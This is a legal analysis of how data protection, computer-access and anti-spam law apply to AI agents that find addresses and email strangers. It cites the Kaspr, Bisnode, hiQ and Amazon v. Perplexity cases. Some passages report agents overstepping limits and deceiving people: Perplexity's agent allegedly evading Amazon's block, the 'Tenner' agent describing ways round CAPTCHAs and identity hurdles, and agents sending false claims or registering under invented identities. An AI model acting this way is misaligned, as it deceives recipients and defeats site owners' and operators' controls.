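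The last breach concerned Kaspr's answers to people who asked where it had found their details. Kaspr told them only that it had used publicly accessible sources. Article 15, the right of access, entitled them to "all available information as to the source". The CNIL accepted that Kaspr might be technically unable to name the source of each person's data, but Kaspr knew some of its database's sources and had listed them in its privacy policy.

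An agent's operator may be able to give a much better answer. The AI Village agent logged where it had found Rob Pike's address, so Sage could have told Pike the exact source. Operators who delete their logs quickly, as data protection law otherwise encourages, can't do this unless they record the source elsewhere. They could keep a one-line note of it for as long as they keep the address.

The CNIL also gave Kaspr six months, until 18 June 2025, to correct these breaches, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay. After 24 days, the penalty would have equalled the original fine, which came to about 0.15 cents per contact. Kaspr had to delete the contact details that members had hidden. If it could not identify those details, it had to inform the people concerned within three months and use their data for nothing else.

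Kaspr went further and deleted its database. It also stopped collecting anything from LinkedIn. On 4 March 2026, the CNIL closed the order without demanding the daily penalty. The CNIL's *Closure of the order issued against KASPR* (2026) mentions no appeal. The order probably mattered more to Kaspr than the fine, because the company sells contact details and has little to offer without them.

### What the first message must contain

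Kaspr's late notices breached Article 14 of the GDPR, which applies when a controller obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned. This includes cases where an AI agent finds an address on a website or buys it from a service like Kaspr. If the agent's operator is a controller and no exemption applies, the operator must give the recipient the notice Article 14 requires.

Under Article 14, a controller must generally inform a person within a reasonable period, and at most one month, after obtaining their data. If the controller will use the data to communicate with the person, it must inform them no later than the first communication. If it plans to disclose the data to another recipient, it must inform them no later than the first disclosure.

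The second limit matters most for an agent that writes to people. A follow-up message with the missing information would be late, even if sent the same afternoon. The second limit also does not seem to extend the one-month deadline, so an agent that saves an address in January and first uses it in March has probably already missed that deadline.

Read literally, the third limit is awkward for agents, because the GDPR's definition of a recipient is wide enough to include a company that processes data for the controller, such as the one hosting the language model. If an agent had included Pike's address in a prompt, the controller would have owed Pike an explanation before the model wrote anything. A court would probably avoid this result, since the same rule would apply to any business that stores a new contact with a cloud provider.

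The information itself covers the following points:

- the controller's identity and contact details, and those of its representative in the EU and its data protection officer, if it has them;
- the purposes of the processing and its lawful basis, including the particular interest if the controller relies on legitimate interests;
- the categories of personal data, such as name, email address and employment history;
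- any recipients, and any planned transfer to a country outside the EU;
- how long the controller will keep the data, or how it will decide this;
- the person's rights, including access, correction, erasure, objection and a complaint to a supervisory authority;
- the source of the data, and whether it was publicly accessible;
- any fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, with meaningful information about the logic behind it.

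The last point will rarely apply to a friendly email, because choosing someone to thank has no such effect. However, Article 21(4) requires the controller to point out the right to object explicitly, and separately from other information, by the time of the first communication.

The email to Pike, with its notices about AI authorship and publication, covered only a small part of this list.

A sufficient notice can be short, but it must identify the operator, so no operator can comply while remaining anonymous. The notice could give the operator's name and address, say that the agent found the recipient's email address in a named code repository, and explain that the operator is testing how agents behave and will delete the address after 30 days. A separate line could say that the recipient can object by replying, and a link could lead to the remaining information. An operator can write this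 once and have the software add it to every message, filling in the source from the log.

### Bisnode and the cost of informing six million people

Article 14(5) contains several exceptions to the duty to inform people. For example, a controller doesn't have to repeat what the person already knows. Companies using public data most often want the exception for cases where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The main case on that exception so far comes from Poland.

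Bisnode, a data company that is now part of Dun & Bradstreet, collected information on people in business from Poland's public registers and used it in reports for clients. Many of these people were sole traders, who run a business in their own name. Bisnode had email addresses for some of them and told those people what it was doing. For the others, it only put a notice on its website, although it had other contact details for them. In March 2019 the Polish supervisory authority, UODO, ordered Bisnode to inform the people it had not contacted and fined it 943,470 złoty, about €221,000.

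More than six million people were affected, according to IAPP's *Polish court overturns DPA's first GDPR fine*. Bisnode had informed 682,000 of them, and more than 12,000 of those, nearly 2%, had objected. If the others had objected at the same rate, they would have sent roughly another 100,000 objections. This suggests how many people miss the chance to object when nobody tells them, though the people Bisnode informed, who had an email address on file, may not be typical.

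Bisnode argued that posting several million letters could threaten its finances. A regional court in Warsaw rejected this argument in December 2019. It held that financial or organisational burden does not amount to disproportionate effort, and that the exception for such effort covers situations "bordering on an inability to provide such information". Bisnode had people's contact details, so it could inform them, and the notice on its website was not enough.

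The court did side with Bisnode on people who had closed their businesses, because UODO had never established whether Bisnode could still reach them. That changed the number of people affected, so the court also annulled the fine and told UODO to reconsider it.

Bisnode appealed on the remaining points and lost in September 2023. Poland's Supreme Administrative Court interpreted the exception even more strictly in *III OSK 2538/21* (Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny, 2023). The GDPR mentions archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as examples, and the court concluded that processing qualifies only if it serves the public interest in a similar way, which commercial processing does not. The scale and cost of informing people are irrelevant, since otherwise a company could escape the duty by collecting more data, while a smaller competitor would have to pay for its letters.

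Bisnode had also argued that the effort of informing people should be weighed against the harm to those who stay uninformed. The court replied that leaving them uninformed is itself a harm to their rights. It made no difference that the registers were public, because the law requires sole traders to appear in them, and being listed does not mean they agree to every later use. After the judgment, UODO's *The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision* (2023) said that the authority had to reconsider the fine and the position of former traders.

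UODO had accepted one use of the exception. The registers also name company officers but contain no contact details for them. Bird & Bird's *A million PLN fine for GDPR* reports that UODO considered that Bisnode did not have to inform these officers, because it would have had to collect more data about them just to send the notice.

### The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping

The EDPB takes a more flexible approach in its draft Guidelines 03/2026. The draft covers private organisations that scrape outside sources, or reuse data that others have scraped, to train generative AI. It leaves out brokers that only collect data for others, so it would not have covered Kaspr.

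To decide whether informing people would take disproportionate effort, the EDPB would weigh the work involved against the effect on people of not knowing. A controller should consider the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards it has adopted. These factors come from the GDPR's preamble, so it is difficult to agree with the Polish court that scale is irrelevant. But the EDPB shares some of the court's caution, and says that controllers should not routinely rely on the exception if they are not processing data for archiving, research or statistics.

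Two examples show when the EDPB would require a developer to inform people individually. In the first, a developer collects a very large amount of social media and forum material going back 20 years, with no direct identifiers and no means of contacting the people in it. Informing each person would take disproportionate effort, so the developer may instead publish a notice on its website and take other protective measures. In the second, a developer collects two years of discussions among 5,000 members of a closed group, including their full names and email addresses. The EDPB considers that this developer must inform each member individually.

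The Polish court would probably not excuse a purely commercial developer in the first example. The two approaches agree about the second example, which is much closer to an agent's position. If 5,000 known email addresses are not too many, the several hundred messages that the AI Village agents sent certainly aren't.

The EDPB considers a robots.txt file relevant to the balance of interests as well as to the choice of sites. People can reasonably expect others to scrape their data for AI training if they upload it to an open platform that warns its users about scraping, but not if the platform blocks scrapers and says it does not allow AI training. The lack of a robots.txt file never amounts to consent.

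This reasoning works less well for a single email address. The EDPB gives the signal weight if people know about it, and few professors know what their university's robots.txt file contains. An agent that uses an ordinary browser might also load a page without requesting the file. Ignoring the file would count against the operator, but probably less than ignoring a request on the page not to send unsolicited email, since the professor may well have written that request.

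The EDPB gives more weight to login walls in its draft. As a safeguard, it suggests excluding data visible only after logging in, such as posts on a social network that requires an account. It also suggests excluding some freely accessible data, if people cannot be expected to realise that it is accessible. Its examples include an online directory where anyone can look up a person's name, address and contact details, and a site that gives scraping software more data than an ordinary visitor would see. The second example is quite similar to the ".patch" method, though neither mentions GitHub. On this point the draft is less favourable to operators than the Kaspr decision, which did not penalise the collection of public contact details.

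These are suggested safeguards, not prohibitions, and the text may change. The consultation ran from 8 July to 30 October 2026, and in mid-November the EDPB's consultation page still had only the first version.

### Applying the rules to one address

Much of the draft makes little sense for an agent that writes to somebody. The EDPB encourages developers to use synthetic data or replace names with placeholders, but the agent needs a person's real details to reach them. The EDPB's concerns about models memorising personal data, or about people feeling watched because of indiscriminate collection, also have little to do with a single lookup. The small scale helps the operator because it reduces the intrusion and makes a fine like Kaspr's unlikely for one polite message.

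But the small scale also removes the best excuse for not informing people. Bisnode would have had to pay for millions of letters, and the developer in the EDPB's first example cannot tell whom to contact. The operator of an agent that has someone's working address can hardly claim that informing that person is impossible, because the agent is about to write to them anyway and the notice would add only a paragraph to the message.

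One objection is that this would make ordinary correspondence unlawful. People at work often find an address on a website and write to it, and almost none of them add a privacy notice. When a human writes, the message and signature often provide much of the required information, which Article 14 does not require the sender to repeat, but they usually leave out the source of the address, the lawful basis and the recipient's rights. Many employers are therefore probably in breach, though regulators sensibly spend their time on other things. An operator can expect similar tolerance for a single message sent through an agent. Tolerance is less likely if the agent sends dozens a day, particularly as recipients cannot tell from the message how the software chose them.

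Researchers have a better argument, because Article 14(5) also covers cases where informing people would make the aims of the processing impossible to achieve or seriously impair them. Someone studying whether people recognise emails written by AI could say that a full notice would ruin the experiment. Even the Polish court's interpretation leaves room for research in the public interest. The researcher would still have to protect the recipients' rights in other ways, including by publishing the information, and show that a notice sent immediately after the reply would not be enough. The AI Village would have struggled to make this argument, because its agent told Pike straight away that it was an AI system.

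Guessed addresses are a partial exception. If a message to one bounces, the agent can't inform the person, and UODO's treatment of company officers suggests that the operator doesn't have to search for a better address just to send a notice. But the operator has little reason to keep the failed address.

The people an agent considers but never contacts are easier to overlook. While deciding whom to thank, an agent may save the addresses and career details of 20 programmers and then write to three. Nothing alerts the other 17 to the processing, and the operator has at most a month to inform them, which would mean sending 17 more unsolicited emails. It would be better for the agent to choose whom to thank before looking up addresses, and to delete its notes on everyone else at once. Article 14 has no express exception for data that a controller deletes within days, but a regulator would have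 little reason to insist on a notice about data that no longer exists.

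## hiQ v. LinkedIn and American law on taking data from public pages

In the United States, unlike in Europe, the law on taking an address from a website mainly protects the website's owner. In the leading case, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a small data company largely won on unauthorised access to computers but lost for breaching the site's terms of use.

The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding one's authorized access. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet. People who suffer certain kinds of loss can also sue under it.

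### How hiQ won its injunction

hiQ used bots to copy names, job titles, work histories and skills from public LinkedIn profiles, and sold analyses of them to employers. One of its products identified the employees whom other companies were most likely to recruit. LinkedIn knew about the business. According to the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), LinkedIn's representatives had attended hiQ's conferences since October 2015, and one of its employees won an award there.

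In a May 2017 letter, LinkedIn told hiQ to stop accessing its site and warned that continuing would violate the CFAA. hiQ sued, and that August the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side while a case continues. The order required LinkedIn to withdraw the letter and remove the technical barriers that kept hiQ from public profiles. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld the injunction in 2019.

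The Ninth Circuit's decision was narrower than a ruling that scraping public pages is legal, which is how people often cite it. hiQ mainly claimed that LinkedIn had interfered with hiQ's customer contracts, and LinkedIn used the CFAA as a defence. Because hiQ would probably have gone out of business without the profiles, it only had to raise "serious questions" about whether that defence would work, rather than show that it was likely to win.

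### Why a public page has no gate

The Ninth Circuit began with the word "authorization", which suggests that people ordinarily need permission to enter. Nobody needs permission to read a public web page, so if the owner turns one visitor away, the court thought, an ordinary speaker would call this a ban, not a lack of authorisation. The history of the CFAA supported this reading, because Congress passed it to stop hacking. The court concluded that the prohibition on unauthorised access covers only information that an owner has marked as private, typically by requiring a password.

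LinkedIn's robots.txt file prohibited bots that lacked its express permission, and its systems blocked about 95 million automated attempts to scrape data every day. In the court's view, these measures did not make the public profiles private.

In June 2021 the US Supreme Court set aside the 2019 ruling and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Van Buren v. United States*, which it had just decided. Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a licence plate database in return for money. He had a valid login, but department policy forbade such searches. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA. Its test is whether the gates are up or down, meaning whether or not a person can enter a system or a particular part of it. Wu quotes this test in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*. Under it, a person who is allowed to enter does not violate the CFAA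 by doing so for a bad reason. Otherwise, the court warned, the statute would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

*Van Buren* concerned people who exceed the access they have, while LinkedIn accused hiQ of having no authorisation at all, so that ruling did not settle the dispute. The Ninth Circuit nonetheless found that it supported hiQ, reasoning that the idea of entering "without authorization" does not fit a page that anyone can open. The court upheld the injunction again in April 2022.

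The members whose profiles hiQ copied had only a small part in the case. LinkedIn argued that the injunction threatened their privacy, and pointed out that more than 50 million members had used a setting that stops LinkedIn from announcing profile changes to their connections. The courts considered their privacy when comparing the harm to each company, but decided that hiQ's likely closure mattered more.

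*hiQ* dealt only with profiles that members had made public, so it does not directly contradict the French fine against Kaspr for collecting hidden details. The larger difference is that the CFAA, unlike the GDPR, imposes no duties on a company once it has the data.

### Why hiQ still lost

hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's User Agreement, under which members promise not to copy other people's profiles by any means, including by hand, and not to use bots. In November 2022 the district court ruled that hiQ had breached this agreement, and the two companies then settled, according to the Wikipedia article *HiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. It had also paid contractors who used fake accounts to view profiles while logged in, which made its position much worse than that of a company reading public pages.

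The two outcomes are consistent because a company can promise not to do something that would otherwise be lawful. The CFAA claim concerned whether hiQ broke into a computer, and the contract claim concerned whether it kept a promise. For the operator of an agent, breaking such a promise is less serious than committing a federal crime, but much easier to do by accident.

### Site terms and visitors who are not logged in

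A contract binds only those who agree to it. Two 2024 decisions from the same district court made it harder for sites to enforce their terms against visitors who have not logged in. Both concerned Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools.

In *Meta v. Bright Data*, Judge Edward Chen, who had also presided over *hiQ*, ruled for Bright Data in January 2024. Bright Data had accepted Meta's terms by holding Facebook and Instagram accounts. But Chen read those terms as governing what people do as users of the services, so they did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Meta had no adequate evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Chen also rejected the argument that anyone who had once accepted the terms could never scrape the sites, even after closing their accounts.

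Judge William Alsup used different reasoning in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* that May. X, formerly Twitter, wanted to use its terms to stop Bright Data from copying and selling public posts. Alsup held that federal copyright law overrode this claim, because the posts belong to X's users and X was in effect trying to create a private copyright in them. X's separate claim about access to its servers failed because X had not plausibly alleged any damage to them.

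Neither judge ruled out that terms can bind someone who is not logged in. Chen's decision depended on the wording of Meta's terms, and another site could write broader ones. American courts also generally want evidence that visitors had notice of the terms and did something to accept them, and a link at the bottom of a page is often not enough.

Agents make this test harder to apply. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did. So if an agent clicks "I agree" while registering an account, its operator has probably accepted the terms without seeing them. An agent may also open a site's terms while looking for a contact page, which few human visitors do, and its log would record that it had loaded them. Whether this gives the operator notice is an open question, but a site suing the operator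 would want the log as evidence.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The scrapers in these cases collected data for their own businesses. Perplexity, an AI company, instead makes an agent that works for its users inside their password-protected accounts. The agent, called the Assistant, is part of Perplexity's Comet browser and can shop on Amazon for them.

According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that it put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025, and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours. In a letter sent on 31 October, Amazon (2025) also complained that Perplexity was hiding the agent's identity and appeared to be putting customers' data at risk. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and California's similar statute. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying (Insurance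 Journal, 2025).

On 9 March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. It relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision that users' permission was not enough to let a rival social network keep accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. On the same reasoning, Amazon's customers could not authorise Perplexity to enter a store from which Amazon had excluded it. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

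On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to agents. The judges held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, and they did not decide whether it had authorisation.

This conclusion depended on how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The court therefore treated the user as accessing the store with the Assistant's help. The Assistant itself could not be responsible, because the CFAA applies to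 persons and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users guilty of conspiracy or aiding a crime for asking an agent to buy something.

The ruling helps companies that make agents more than it helps the people who use them. Eric Goldman warns, in comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), that if the user is the one who accesses a site, the user may also be the one who gets sued. The court noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service for users. According to Wu, those terms let Amazon close the accounts of customers who send in unauthorised agents, but the court record contains no sign that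 it has closed any.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, and was telling people who tried to shop with it that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use.

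The case is not over, because the August ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction and relied on the evidence available at the time. Different evidence about how Comet works could change the result.

### Whether the operator accesses a site the agent chose

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that when an agent looks up a stranger's address, the operator is the one who accesses the website. This is an inference, because the Comet user had an Amazon account and asked for help in Amazon's store, whereas an operator who asks an agent to perform acts of kindness has not named any website and may never have heard of the ones it visits.

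Liability under the CFAA requires intentional access. A prosecutor would probably struggle to prove that an operator intended to access a site that the agent chose without the operator's knowledge. That defence would weaken if the operator read the logs or received a complaint and still let the agent continue.

Wu proposes that courts should ask whose purposes the agent was serving. Under this test, an agent carrying out the user's task would have the same access rights as the user, even if it runs on the agent company's servers. If the company uses the session for its own purposes, the company would be responsible for that access. Many agents now run on their provider's machines, so Wu worries that a test based on whose computer contacts the site will soon give arbitrary results. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a company with more control over its agent might count as accessing a site.

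Wu's test works well for a shopping trip, which has an obvious end, but less well for a broad goal such as performing an act of kindness, which almost any website could help with. The location of the computer would make little difference in the AI Village, because Sage both provided the computers and set the goal. The position of a hobbyist who rents an agent from a company is less certain, because the company's computer contacts the site but the hobbyist sets the task.

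### Three ways of getting an address

Anyone can load a public commit record, such as the one that contained Rob Pike's address, without a password, so reading it is probably not unauthorised access under *hiQ*. The same is true of the ".patch" method, even if the programmer has hidden the address on their profile, because that setting changes what the profile displays but doesn't restrict access to the commit. Hiding the address therefore makes little or no difference under the CFAA, although it weakens an operator's case under the GDPR.

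A site that sued anyway would have trouble showing harm. A civil claim of this kind under the CFAA normally requires a loss of at least $5,000, and the loss must come from technological harm, such as corrupted files. Viewing one page causes no such harm. The owner of the address is even less likely to have a claim, because the agent did nothing to that person's computer.

Suppose an agent logs in to an alumni directory with its operator's own account. The operator has a valid password, and *Van Buren* suggests that using it for a disapproved purpose does not make the access unauthorized. But the Supreme Court left open whether limits in a contract or policy can make access unauthorized. *Power Ventures* also remains good law, so an operator who continues after the directory has revoked access runs a real risk of liability under the CFAA.

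The risk is greater if the agent logs in with somebody else's password or opens an account under an invented identity. An agent that reaches a login page during a task may well try to register, because it treats the sign-up form like any other form. An operator can prevent this by requiring approval before the agent creates any account.

GitHub's acceptable use policies, for example, have long barred people from using information from the site to send unsolicited emails to its users, however they obtained the information. The ban is not limited to emails that sell something, so a thank-you note to a programmer appears to break it if the address came from GitHub.

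An operator who has a GitHub account, or whose agent opened one for them, has agreed to these policies. If the agent is not logged in, the operator can rely on *Meta v. Bright Data*, though their argument may be weaker than Bright Data's was. GitHub's terms define a user to include someone who only visits the site, so the dispute would probably be about whether the visitor ever accepted the terms. Alsup's copyright reasoning would also help less, because GitHub would be trying to protect its users from unwanted email rather than control who copies their work.

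GitHub would most likely close the account. It could sue for breach of contract, but a few polite emails would cause it hardly any measurable loss. The programmer who received the email is not a party to GitHub's agreement with the operator, so they would usually have to complain to GitHub. Some anti-spam statutes also penalise harvesting addresses, regardless of a site's terms.

### California's privacy statute

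The California Consumer Privacy Act is one of the American laws closest to the GDPR, since it gives residents rights to learn what a business knows about them and to have it deleted. It applies to for-profit businesses that operate in California and meet at least one of three thresholds:

- annual gross revenue above $26.625 million;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 Californian residents or households a year;
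- earning at least half of annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

A hobbyist whose agent writes to a few dozen programmers meets none of these thresholds, and would not normally count as a business anyway. Sage is probably outside the statute too, because it is a non-profit. The GDPR has no comparable size threshold, so an organisation too small for the Californian statute can still be a controller with the full set of duties.

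Even a company large enough for the statute to apply has fewer duties when it uses public sources, because the statute's definition of personal information excludes publicly available information. The exclusion covers information that the business reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public, such as an email address on a personal website. The GDPR still protects an address published this way.

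The exclusion does not cover information that someone has disclosed only to a specific audience, so a phone number that a LinkedIn member shows only to direct connections would probably remain protected. A company like Kaspr could therefore face duties in California over the same hidden details that led to its French fine, if it did enough business there. An email address that its owner has hidden on their profile but published in a commit is harder to classify.

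## Anti-spam statutes applied to four emails from agents

Whether anti-spam statutes cover a message depends mostly on what it promotes, and four cases show the statutes' limits. The first is the thank-you note that agents in the AI Village sent to Rob Pike. The second is a set of earlier emails in which the same project's agents promoted a benefits tool to NGOs and a puzzle game to journalists. In the third, which Fast Company reported, a Stanford student's agent wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin about one of his papers. In the fourth, an agent that was trying to make money emailed Bruce Schneier, an American security expert.

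No court appears to have ruled on any of these emails, so how each statute applies to them has to be inferred from its wording. Each statute also has territorial limits, but imagining that each email arrived in every country makes the statutes easier to compare.

### The agent that had to turn $4.75 into $10

Schneier published two such emails in full on 2 September 2026 in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first was signed "Tenner (the agent)". The sender described itself as an autonomous instance of Claude with full control of a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and a limited budget for using the model. It wrote that it had 24 hours to raise the wallet's balance to $10, and that its operator had forbidden it to use the operator's identity, to forge documents or defeat identity checks, or to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

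Most of the email explains why the agent was failing. In 20 hours, other obstacles had always stopped it before an identity check could. CAPTCHAs kept it off several social networks, and GitHub refused connections from its server. Payment services such as Stripe and PayPal would have taken days to release any earnings. A marketplace for AI agents admitted it without an identity check, but the only task that paid out quickly enough required a stake of $13.27 for a chance at $10.50.

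In the email, the agent also wrote that websites block agents that identify themselves just as they block agents that hide, which rewards hiding. It added that it had set up a working email address for itself without a domain, bank card or phone number. It used a free service that assigns a name to any server, and an old mail standard that allows delivery to such a name. Other mail servers accepted six of the seven messages it sent.

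After links to a full ledger and a list of the obstacles, the email closed with "No ask. It is free, and I would rather it were used than funded." It requested neither money nor a reply. The mention of funding may hint slightly at a request, since the agent needed another $5.25, but on its face the message was a research note.

The second email, from a different agent, was slightly more promotional. The agent described a survey of servers on Lemmy, a discussion network. Eight of the servers had put instructions in their sign-up forms that seemed designed to catch bots. The agent suggested that Schneier might find the work "worth a link".

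Everything known about Tenner's task comes from the email. When a reader wondered whether a human was posing as an agent, Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing. Under the statutes, whether the message was spam depends on its content and purpose, so it would matter little whether a human or an agent sent it.

### When an email is commercial under CAN-SPAM

The main American statute, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, deals mainly with commercial email. The U.S. Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022) defines this as a message whose primary purpose is "the commercial advertisement or promotion of a commercial product or service". Promoting the content of a website run for a commercial purpose also counts.

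The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the statute, says in its guide for businesses that the rules cover single emails as well as bulk mail, with no exception for mail between businesses. The FTC puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 for each email that breaks the rules.

Anti-spam statutes clearly cover the email that some agents send. *I Sent 124 Cold Emails as an AI. Here's What Actually Happened* (JackMiniAI, 2026) describes an agent that writes every morning to dentists, lawyers and accountants in New York, offering to check their Google Maps listings for $299. None of the 124 recipients had hired it. If all 124 emails had broken the rules, the maximum penalty would have been about $6.6 million, though nothing suggests that they did.

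Messages that mix advertising with other content are harder. Under the FTC's rule, which the eCFR's *Primary purpose* sets out, such a message is commercial if a reasonable recipient would conclude from the subject line that it contains an advertisement. It is also commercial if a reasonable recipient would conclude from the body that advertising is its primary purpose. Relevant factors include how much of the message is advertising, whether the advertising comes first, and how the design draws attention to it. (A separate test covers messages that combine advertising with business the recipient has already agreed to, such as a receipt.)

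This test is convenient for agents because it depends on how the message reads, not on what the software was trying to achieve. Tenner was trying to make money, but its email offered nothing for sale and a reasonable reader would take it for a report on website security, so CAN-SPAM probably does not cover it. The law could easily have applied if the agent had offered Schneier a longer version of the report for $6.

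The Pike email is an easier case. It was six paragraphs of thanks, with a link to the project under the signature. Under the statute, even a link to a company's website does not by itself make a message commercial. The email to Shevlin asked about philosophy and advertised nothing.

The emails to NGOs and journalists were promotional throughout, but that may not be enough to bring them under the statute, because its definition applies the word "commercial" to both the promotion and the product. A free benefits checker from a non-profit is probably not a commercial product. The puzzle game's status is less clear, because free games often earn money from advertising or later sales. If the AI Village's game earned no money in these ways, the emails promoting it probably fell outside the statute too.

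Even if CAN-SPAM had applied to the four emails, it would not have covered their worst feature, the false statements in the body. The Act prohibits misleading subject lines and false information about who sent a message, but it does not generally ban false claims elsewhere in an email. Someone challenging an invented testimonial would have to use other law, such as the general ban on deceptive business practices.

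### Who sends an email that an agent wrote

CAN-SPAM places most of its duties on the person who "initiates" a message. The U.S. Code defines initiating as originating or transmitting the message, or procuring someone else to do so, and more than one person can initiate the same email. Procuring means intentionally paying or inducing "another person" to send it.

An agent is not a person, so an operator who instructs one does not procure anything in this sense. It makes more sense to treat the operator as originating the email through the agent, just as a shop originates the newsletters that its mailing software sends.

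An operator could object that mailing software sends what someone has written, whereas nobody at the AI Village chose to advertise a puzzle game to a particular journalist. This is a reasonable point about fault, but the statute mentions intent only in its definition of procuring, not in the part about originating. A court would probably reject the operator's argument, because it would mean that nobody originated the agent's emails and that anyone could avoid the statute by giving an agent a vague enough goal.

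The British and Canadian statutes use different verbs. The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR) apply to anyone who sends marketing or "instigates" its sending. According to the ICO's *How do we comply with the PECR electronic mail marketing rules?*, a person is likely to be instigating if they encourage, incite, incentivise or ask someone else to send it. Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL) prohibits sending a message, or causing or permitting someone to send it. "Permitting" could cover an operator who notices that an agent has started writing sales pitches and leaves it running, though the word applies less clearly when no other person is involved.

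The ICO's report *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) concludes that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by having an agentic system handle a campaign. This is a regulator's opinion about online advertising, but it would be odd to treat an agent's emails more leniently.

Mail providers are mostly not liable under anti-spam law. CAN-SPAM excludes "routine conveyance", meaning the automatic handling of a message when someone else has identified the recipients or provided their addresses. The ICO likewise says that a webmail service or bulk email platform is not normally responsible for what its customers send.

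A company that hosts the agent itself has a weaker claim to this exclusion, because if its software picked the recipients, then in a literal sense no other person identified them. The company would argue that its customer identified them by using the software. This argument would often be convincing, especially if the customer asked for a sales campaign, but less so if the customer set a goal that had nothing to do with email.

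### What a commercial email must contain, and who can sue

The sender of an unsolicited commercial email in the United States must clearly identify it as an advertisement, explain how to opt out, and include the sender's postal address. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) accepts a current street address, a registered Post Office box or a registered private mailbox. After an opt-out request, the sender has ten business days to stop.

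Tenner's instructions would have made compliance almost impossible. The opt-out address must keep working for at least 30 days, but the agent had only 24 hours for its task. It also had no postal address of its own and was not allowed to use its operator's identity. An operator who wants to stay anonymous in this way in effect rules out lawful commercial email. The agent might still send commercial email if it decided that selling something was the quickest way to get $10.

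Under the U.S. Code, even technically accurate information about a message's origin is misleading if the initiator obtained the sending address by false pretences. An agent that invents a human name and birth date to register a webmail account, and then sends an advertisement from it, may break this rule even if the advertisement is honest. Relaying a message through another computer is also unlawful if the purpose is to disguise its origin. The second agent that wrote to Schneier used a relay, but it said so and explained that most mail providers rejected mail from its own server.

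Under CAN-SPAM, the FTC, certain other agencies, state authorities, and internet access providers harmed by a violation can sue, but recipients cannot. States can claim up to $250 per message, and providers up to $25, or $100 if the message disguises its origin. Most of these claims have an overall cap, which a court can triple if the sender acted knowingly or harvested addresses.

An agent's operator would have two possible defences to a state's claim for damages. For most violations, the state must show that the operator knew what was happening or that the circumstances implied it. An operator who never reads the outgoing mail might deny knowing about the first few messages, but could hardly do so after complaints arrive. A court may also reduce damages if the operator took reasonable care to prevent violations. A program that checks every outgoing message for an opt-out notice would be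 better evidence of such care than an instruction telling the agent to include one.

Sage's non-profit status gives it a further advantage. The FTC has the same jurisdiction under CAN-SPAM as under the FTC Act, which generally excludes genuine non-profits. A state attorney general could still act against Sage.

Individuals may have better prospects under state law. CAN-SPAM overrides most state rules on commercial email but leaves in place those against falsity and deception. California, for instance, lets recipients claim up to $1,000 for an unsolicited commercial email with a falsified origin or a misleading subject line. These laws would not help Pike, because the email he received was not commercial and stated that an AI system had sent it.

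### Consent and direct marketing in the EU

CAN-SPAM allows a first commercial email and lets the recipient refuse later ones, whereas Article 13 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before the first direct marketing email to a natural person. The exception for existing customers does not cover an agent writing to a stranger it has looked up. The sender must not conceal their identity and must give a valid address for opting out.

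The directive works through national laws, which differ on email to business addresses. Article 13 leaves member states to decide how to protect companies and other legal persons. Germany generally requires prior express consent even for advertising sent to businesses. In France, the CNIL accepts unsolicited email to a work address if the message relates to the recipient's job, as long as the recipient was informed and can easily object. An agent promoting a benefits tool to a named charity worker could therefore need consent in Germany but not in France.

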